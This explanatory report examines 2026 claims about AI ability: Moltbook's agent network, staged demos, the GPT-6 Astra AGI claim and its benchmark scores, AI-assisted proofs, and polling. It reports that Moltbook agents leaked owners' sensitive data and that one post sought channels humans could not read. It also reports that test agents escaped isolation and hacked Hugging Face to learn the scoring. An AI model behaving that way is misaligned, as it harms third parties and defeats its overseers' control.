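After that, a scheduler woke the agent at regular intervals. OpenClaw loaded a file describing the agent's personality (SOUL.md) and another summarising its history (MEMORY.md). The model then read recent posts and chose whether to post, comment or vote. It could also update its memory file, so one day's posts could influence the next day's.

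All this could happen while the owner was asleep, but people had written much of what the model read beforehand. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes OpenClaw's template for the personality file: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's own instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent, so an agent that read both and then posted about its own existence was more or less following instructions.

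### The posts that impressed people

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that agents were adding nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Some agents announced a religion called Crustafarianism. Others declared humanity obsolete or appeared to be inventing a secret language. One post called for private spaces where neither the server nor humans could read agents' messages to each other.

Elon Musk said the site marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI could surpass human intelligence, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared screenshots of the post about private spaces. He called what was happening on Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. (In AI, a takeoff is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in what machines can do.)

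Karpathy soon qualified this in a follow-up copied on Hacker News, where he called the site a "dumpster fire" of spam and scams, with many "explicitly prompted and fake posts/comments" meant to earn advertising money. He still thought a network of agents on this scale was unprecedented and its later effects were hard to predict. Fortune (2026) dates these remarks to late on Friday 30 January, two days after the site opened.

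The post he had shared was written by a human pretending to be a bot, MIT Technology Review found, as reported by Business Today (2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several other viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. According to Futurism, the technologist Perry Metzger compared Moltbook to a Rorschach test because people saw in it what they expected to see.

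### 17,000 owners

On 31 January the security company Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that researchers found a key in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser, and that this key let them read and change almost everything. They confirmed that they could make changes by editing an existing post. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register agents in bulk or post as an agent with an ordinary web request, and the site never checked whether an AI was involved.

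The numbers don't quite support Wiz's conclusion that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had posted anything by 2 February. That is close to the number of owners, so the ratio of 88 agents to each owner mostly reflects accounts that had never posted. The ratio also doesn't show who wrote the posts, because someone with one agent might type every word and someone with a hundred might leave them all to the scheduler.

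Wiz did establish that nobody should have relied on Moltbook's claim to exclude humans, but some researchers did. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having "no human users in the interaction loop".

### Looking for people in the timing

Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to separate human influence from autonomous posting by measuring how regularly each account posted. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person tells it to post whenever they feel like it. Li used the coefficient of variation:

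coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose one account posts at gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, and another at gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The gaps average four hours in both cases, but the first account has a coefficient of variation of about 0.18 and the second about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced, with the rest in between.

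The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at a random half of its wakings would have a coefficient of about 0.7, too high to count as autonomous. A single long interruption can raise the coefficient further. If 19 gaps between posts are exactly four hours and one is 44 hours, the coefficient is about 1.45. An otherwise regular agent would therefore look human-influenced if its owner closed a laptop for nearly two days. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, which would have the same effect unless the calculation leaves that gap out.

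Li treats the shutdown as the main check on the method. When the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the restart had cancelled every agent's login, so even the most independent agent needed its owner to reconnect it. The accounts that returned early may just be the ones whose owners were paying attention. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the agents with regular timing came back before the human operators did, which is hard to reconcile with the six-hour figure.

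Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had gone viral:

| Theme | First account's timing | Share of posts before the shutdown | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Promoting cryptocurrency | Irregular | Fell by a factor of about 2.5 | |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 0.43% | 0.06% |
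| "My human" | Not classified | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% | 0.48% |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" because none began with a clearly autonomous account. But if only 15.3% of accounts were clearly autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include none of them about half the time. The declines after the shutdown are also ambiguous. Li attributes the phrase "my human" to the site's instructions rather than to people's prompting, yet its use fell more steeply than mentions of consciousness, religion or cryptocurrency.

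Luo and colleagues applied Li's measure to agents they had matched with their owners' accounts on X. Of the roughly 4,200 that had posted often enough to be measured, 2,142 (about half) counted as human-influenced. Another test, which looked for human habits such as going quiet overnight, flagged only 942. Neither figure can be checked, because nobody has a set of Moltbook posts with known authorship. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that public traces alone can't establish how much of the activity humans prompted.

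There is good evidence that software sent some of the posts. Lewis found that an agent called Dominus, which had posted about whether it was conscious, published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone can type. But a person can still choose the subject and let a program do the writing, so Lewis goes too far in thinking that timing like this rules out human puppeteering. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agents to programmable personas because people can direct them in this way, and Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's phrase "more puppetry than autonomy".

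Human direction doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior either. Luo and colleagues report that 34.6% of the agents they studied disclosed sensitive information about their owners, sometimes about health or money. Few owners would have asked for that. The agents had presumably picked up the information from everyday use and repeated it unsupervised. This is a kind of autonomy, but it does little to suggest general intelligence.

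Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* offers a simpler explanation for the many posts about consciousness, Moltbook's most famous theme, than a hoax or the agents becoming conscious. Anthropic's Claude, which ran many of the agents, has a documented tendency to drift into discussing consciousness when it talks to copies of itself.

The agents also interacted much less than the screenshots suggested. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented back only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may have been a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online. Meta still bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

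### The Turk

People were secretly operating supposedly automatic machines long before computers existed. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a chess-playing machine, later known as the Turk, which he had built to impress Empress Maria Theresa. A chess master hidden inside its cabinet moved the pieces with levers and magnets. The Turk won most of its games, including one against Napoleon, and its owners exhibited it until shortly before a fire destroyed it in 1854. No full explanation appeared until 1857.

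Many people had guessed the secret by then. A Baltimore newspaper reported that two youths had seen the player William Schlumberger climb out of the machine. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Turk must contain a person because it sometimes lost, and a real chess machine never would. The Turk did contain a person, but Poe's reasoning was wrong, since chess programs later lost many games. Li's method similarly assumes that a machine will be regular and that irregularity reveals a human.

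A spectator could have found out how the machine worked by searching the cabinet during a game, which the owners had good reason to prevent. Wiz made a comparable inspection of Moltbook and found the exposed key within minutes.

### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person's hands and answer spoken questions immediately. It appeared to follow a ball hidden under moving cups and to invent a geography game after seeing a map. Google's staff had shown the model still images and typed their questions, and someone read those prompts aloud for the video's voiceover.

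The typed prompts also gave the model more help than viewers could see. According to Alexander Chen's Google blog post *How it’s Made* (2023), the prompt for the cup game numbered the three positions and worked through two swaps before asking about another. Chen acknowledges that the model sometimes made mistakes when the swap involved two empty cups. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* notes that the prompt for the geography game explained the rules and gave examples of right and wrong guesses, so Gemini did not invent the game.

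Google published Chen's post on the same day as the video, so anyone who compared the two could spot the difference. Most viewers presumably watched only the video, whose description mentioned faster responses but not the still images. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made the discrepancy widely known. Android Authority reported that by 7 December one of Gemini's leaders was directing people to the post.

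Four days later, Google's Sissie Hsiao still insisted that "the video is completely real" because the prompts and responses were genuine (Fortune, 2023). That fairly describes the words but not the task, because a model watching a live scene has to identify which moments matter, and Google's staff had already done that by choosing the stills.

### Integral AI's announcement

In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo start-up led by former Google employees, announced the "world's first AGI-capable model". In its press release, Integral AI set out three conditions for AGI. The system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar areas without existing data or human help, do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. The company said robots had learned new skills without supervision in its tests.

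The energy condition would be easy to document. A person uses about 100 watts, so learning a skill in 50 hours takes about 5 kilowatt-hours. Integral AI could have named a skill and published a meter reading, but the release gives no energy figures and cites no benchmark, paper or outside tester. It also omits the number of skills the robots learned, and a robot that learned only three would be far from general.

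This was enough for at least one interviewer, Danaylov (2025), who talked to the chief executive and, in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, called it "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived". A claim with so little detail is hard to disprove because there is almost nothing to check. This one may be true, but outsiders have no more reason to believe it than if the company had made it up.

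### What outsiders can check

A demonstration can also mislead when nobody has hidden or edited anything, if the model has already learned from similar material. Lewis argues that remarks agents made about Moltbook before 5 February can't have come from training, because the models had finished training before the site existed. That is convincing for details about the site, but the models could have learned about conscious machines and robot uprisings from science fiction, where both ideas are common. In 2024 Lewis created a character bot on an app called Butterflies, and within hours it was posing as a malevolent AGI that wanted to destroy cities, although it could not write the one-line program that prints "hello world".

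| Way of misleading | Example | Check | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden human labour | The Turk | Search the machine while it plays | 87 years for a full explanation |
| Hidden human labour | Moltbook | Find out who can post and who controls the accounts | Three days for the open database; about a week for the post Karpathy shared |
| Selected or edited output | The Gemini video | Compare the footage with the exact prompts and images | About a day |
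| Material already seen in training | Moltbook's posts on consciousness | Set new tasks that test the claimed ability | No single date |
| No outside access | Integral AI's model | Let independent testers choose the tasks | Nothing in the announcement to expose |

These checks can catch an honest company's mistakes as well as a hoax, but each covers only part of the problem. For example, even with full transcripts, Eugene Goostman's persona would still have excused his bad answers. Independent testers also need to report their setup, since GPT-6 Astra's score on one benchmark depended heavily on which harness the testers used.

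The Google and Moltbook demonstrations were exposed quickly partly by luck, because Google had published its prompts and Moltbook had left its database unsecured. A company that staged a demonstration and kept its prompts and database private could probably fool people for much longer, as the Turk's owners did.

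## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought AGI was here. Integral AI had made a similar claim nine months earlier, but gave outsiders nothing to check. ARC Prize, by contrast, had tested Astra independently, and paying customers would soon be able to use it. Most of the argument has therefore been about whether Astra's abilities amount to AGI, not whether it has them.

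### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

People had already called earlier models AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen said it of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and others said it of GPT-5 later that year. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in spring 2026 that AGI was already here. In April 2026, Brockman himself still spoke of AGI as something in the future, saying in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models would "go to AGI".

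On a podcast days before Astra's launch, Sam Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that he also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance.

Brockman was more enthusiastic at the press briefing for Astra. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he gave his personal view: "I do think we're there", according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. He was more tentative about whether people would one day trace AGI to Astra, saying only that "it might be about this model". Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" after leaving users to decide whether Astra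 qualified.

Brockman had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but said it "hasn't played out like that at all".

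The interviewer asked whether AGI would require a model that keeps learning after its release. Brockman called the mechanism a detail, saying that if a system adapts to its user, it doesn't matter whether it does so by changing its internal numbers or by writing notes to itself. This is one of the positions in the expert dispute over lasting learning. But his argument relies heavily on notes, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on what it could carry forward from one step to the next.

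On 6 September Huang posted, "AGI has arrived." Brockman shared the post and hedged again, writing that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by a research association, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Altman did not either. This makes all three statements very hard to disprove, especially Brockman's, since he did not commit to a particular model.

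### Headlines about a hedged remark

Business Standard noted that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI, but headlines would have given many readers a different impression. Fried's headline attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI, although her article described Brockman's personal belief and said that Astra "could eventually be seen" as the arrival of AGI. The headline of Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* said that "OpenAI says the AGI era is here", while the article said the model might mark the beginning of that era.

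Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, correctly attributed the claim to Brockman but left out his doubt. The summary accompanying her article went further, reporting that Brockman said Astra "qualifies as AGI", although he had left that question to users. Some editors kept the uncertainty. For example, ynet's Hebrew headline, translated into English, reports OpenAI's claim that "we may have already reached AGI".

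The claim came from Brockman himself, who said "we're there" and ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Most of the headlines left out that he was giving a personal opinion and wasn't sure which model to credit. Someone who read only the headlines could easily think that OpenAI had tested Astra against a standard for AGI and announced that it had passed.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest independent evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. In late July the best model scored 30.2%, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Six weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra with one harness and 99.9% with another.

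The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue them. It is a bit like the difference between a player who remembers her earlier thinking and one who has to rely on an index card. (Business Standard's account, in which the standard test strips out Astra's memory after every move, is slightly too strong, because the notes survive.)

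ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous scores come from different rows of the table. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% when it could keep its reasoning. Its score with the Standard harness more than tripled between low and maximum effort, but effort made little difference when it could keep its reasoning. This suggests that much of Astra's trouble with the Standard harness came from having to reconstruct what it had already worked out, rather than from the games themselves.

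Either score is defensible. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for comparisons between companies and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under those conditions, which Astra did not do. But the people who played these games could remember what they had just been thinking, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to their conditions.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who finished. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because the baseline excludes players who failed to finish a level, it is, if anything, a demanding one.

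The result also surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. But ARC Prize's measure counts actions rather than computation, and the maximum-effort run cost $17,332.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after Astra met it. It declined because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games. The games also cover only a small range of skills, whereas ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire.

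### Paid work and older tests

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company published results on office tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows, the score rose from 13.3% to 41.4%. These are large improvements, but they don't show whether Astra outperforms people at most jobs.

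OpenAI's GDPval test, published in September 2025, comes closer. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, and a GDPval score would have been the most relevant result OpenAI could have published for its own definition of AGI. The developer newsletter Tech Trenches (2026) found no GDPval result in Astra's launch announcement or the accompanying technical report. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, and a high score would not have proved that Astra meets the definition, because GDPval sets single tasks rather than whole jobs that last for months.

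The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures how many human jobs a machine can do, and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design.

For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models, which is risky because a newer model does not necessarily do better at everything. The Society acknowledges that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence, so its review is most useful as a list of what remains to be tested.

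### The critics, and a case for "barely competent" AGI

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra can check this prediction. If he is right, Astra fails ARC Prize's working criterion, which allows no such gaps, but it might still count as "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale, which allows them.

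Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She said the charter's definition depends on what societies choose to pay for, and so undervalues things like care and ethical judgement. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to support that verdict. Her argument is a good reason to reject both Brockman's confidence that Astra is AGI and anyone's certainty that it is not.

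Gary Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He said Astra met only one or two of ten criteria, the tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. The technology advisory firm Forrester complained that Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifted the debate to harder tasks, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus had published those tasks the year before that definition, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that hardly any human could do some of them. Scoring Astra on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* would have been a better reply to Huang.

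Forrester thinks AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent". Unlike Brockman and Huang, it published its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools, and it expected AGI to develop in four stages. Forrester judges that Astra only just passes on learning, and that what it learns doesn't last beyond a session. It calls collaboration "the thin leg" because current models don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

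The evidence for tool-building is better. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for navigation, then one for combat, and then one to predict the guards' patrols. Forrester mentions this alongside the 62.7% score, but it happened in a separate setup called PRO-LONG, which gave Astra a place to run code.

A larger problem is that the first stage only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. This describes a useful office tool better than it describes general intelligence, and it conflicts with the charter's requirement that a system be highly autonomous. Forrester set this standard beforehand and has shown that Astra meets it, but many people would not call the standard AGI.

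### Proofs by other models

On 8 September, two days after Huang's post, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. A much simpler equation can do this. If a quantity x starts at 1 and always grows at a rate of x², then

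x = 1 / (1 − t)

so it becomes infinite at time t = 1. OpenAI's proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

An unreleased model, not Astra, found the Navier-Stokes proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it together. That equals about a century of continuous work by a single agent. According to the AGI Society, the model was more capable than Astra, which OpenAI used afterwards to help verify the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credited AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary.

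The other proof came from Anthropic, a rival company, where the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of 1/2.

| | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
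|---|---|---|
| System | Unreleased OpenAI model | Internal version of Claude, working with Alpöge |
| Published as | A 166-page paper and Lean code | A four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code |
| Checks | The code compiled, and mathematicians generally think the proof is correct | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November |
| $1 million prize | OpenAI does not intend to claim it | Undecided in early December |

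Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An accepted proof could still mislead if the code stated a slightly different problem or included an extra assumption. Before the checks were complete, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, put the chance that the Riemann proof was correct at 98 to 99%, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). He wanted confirmation that the proof proved the intended hypothesis.

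According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent tools matched Alpöge's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to the one already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

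Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a full, readable account of the Riemann proof by early December, and that the institute's president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The Navier–Stokes paper is also hard to read. One mathematician said it was "not written for humans", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

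These proofs are much harder to dismiss as evidence of ability than an impressive conversation, because Lean checks that each step follows logically. They provide little evidence about Astra in particular. They are more relevant to Brockman's looser claim about an "era", since the unreleased OpenAI model might turn out to be his "next one".

But mathematics is unusual because software such as Lean can check the work, and there is no equivalent for tasks such as managing a hospital ward. People also contributed to both results. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach before it "outpaced" him. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, believes that OpenAI or its agents knew more about the pair's approach than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. If Buckmaster is right, the agents invented less of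 the argument than they appeared to.

### Who stood to gain

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Brockman spoke, and investors had valued it at $852 billion. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* made a similar point about the timing of Brockman's claim, but said he might be right.

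Huang had an even more direct interest in the claim, because a customer who believes that more chips produced AGI has a good reason to buy more. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and 400,000 more were on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

A share sale may delay an announcement rather than hasten it. Alpöge told Anthropic's chief executive about his proof on 15 November, but suggests that he held it back until after the company's shares began trading that Thursday, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

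OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once required it to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until it reached AGI. Tech Trenches cites reports that the 2023 version defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, so a benchmark score could not have qualified Astra. On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the deal so that payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Brockman's welcome to the AGI era came 129 days later. He told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

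The amendment removed one motive for declaring AGI, despite how suspicious the sequence looks, because OpenAI could no longer escape its payments that way. It also made AGI much easier to declare. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to demand proof, because it stood to lose revenue if OpenAI reached AGI. By September, Brockman could say "we're there" without costing Microsoft anything.

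## How the public and governments reacted in 2026

Greg Brockman said on 3 September 2026 that he thought AGI was here. The effect of his claim is hard to separate from the effects of other events around that time. Americans were already hearing a lot of alarming news about AI. In July, agents built by his company had broken into another firm's computers. Nine days after his remark, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development. By the end of the month, President Trump had signed an executive order about what the government should call AI, and six companies had signed a safety agreement at the White House.

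### The order of events

The July breach began as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could attack computer systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they escaped and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that neither company knew at first. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

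The breach gave people a more concrete reason to worry than anything Brockman said. It is good evidence that agents can do serious harm nobody asked for, but weaker evidence of general intelligence, because a program that could only break into computers would alarm its victims just as much.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The United States and China resume official talks on AI after a gap since 2024 |
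| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 3 September | Brockman says he thinks AGI is here |
| Early September | A researcher quits Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development |
| 15 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headline a forum in Washington on controlling AI |
| Late September | Xi Jinping visits Washington, and the two governments agree to a dialogue on superintelligence |
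| 29 September | Trump signs the order on terminology, and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| December | American officials and the companies discuss how to carry out the accord |

The American and Chinese governments were talking about AI again two months before the breach and four months before Brockman's remark, so neither event can have restarted the talks. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) attributes Amodei's essay to warnings from current and former Anthropic employees, not to OpenAI's new model. In the essay, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed that AI development needed pacing.

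The dates are much less helpful for explaining public opinion. The claim, the resignation and the essay all came within ten days, and the September polls on AI risk began after all three. A poll that asked a new question on 15 September could measure how worried people were then, but showing whether they had been less worried on 2 September would require an earlier poll that asked the same question.

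### Did opinion move?

In a Reuters poll of 1,277 American adults, run with the polling company Ipsos and completed on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of 3 points in either direction.

That margin applies to each poll separately. The margin for the change between two polls is larger, because either could be off. If the August poll was about as precise as the September one, then

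margin for the change = √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The true change could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. The record high is also weak evidence of a rise. If Reuters/Ipsos asked the question every month, September was the seventh reading, and the latest of seven readings would be the highest one time in seven by chance.

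The poll gives little reason to think Brockman's claim moved opinion. It can't rule out a small effect, but it makes a sudden jump of 10 or 15 points very unlikely.

Two other repeated questions also show little movement:

| Question | Before the claim | After the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters/Ipsos, adults) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% on 17–20 September |
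| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac, adults) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% on 24–27 September |
| Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | Roughly the same in August 2025 | 62% on 30 September–5 October |

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults for its September poll, which had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. In its release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university calls the answer on daily life "little changed". The third row comes from Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The two polls in that row are more than a year apart, so worry could have risen and fallen in between. But it would be a strange coincidence if the claim, the breach and the warnings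 had all frightened people and worry had then returned to its starting level.

Americans did turn against AI, but mostly before the summer of 2026. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI was likely to harm them, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). A Bentley University and Gallup survey described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Opinion may have stopped worsening by the summer. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March survey, 42% of people expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years (*AI Topline*, 2026), compared with 39% in June and July (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026).

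People were also complaining that AI was moving too fast before the claim was made. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them held that view. In an Ipsos tracking survey from before Astra's release, 66% already did. Ipsos also found in September 2025 that 80% of Americans thought the world in general was changing too fast, so some people who say this about AI might say it about almost anything new.

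If the September rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, the calls for a slowdown are more likely to have caused it than Brockman's claim. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted slower development and more oversight. Fewer people probably noticed Brockman's hedged remark at a press briefing.

None of these polls' headline questions asked whether AGI had arrived. Like Pew's question about concern and excitement, they measure how people feel about AI in general, and those feelings are a poor guide to whether people think AGI is here. Brockman's announcement would have come later than expected for anyone who still held the median forecast from the 2023 AIMS survey.

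### How much danger people see

Pollsters also asked several times in 2026 whether AI might destroy or overpower humanity. Depending on the question, between about a quarter and three-quarters of Americans gave a worried answer. Fox News and the magazine The Argument asked before the claim, and the others asked after it. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports The Argument's results, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos figures.

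| Poll | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March | 1,004 voters | 52% extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 voters | 27% think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
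| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
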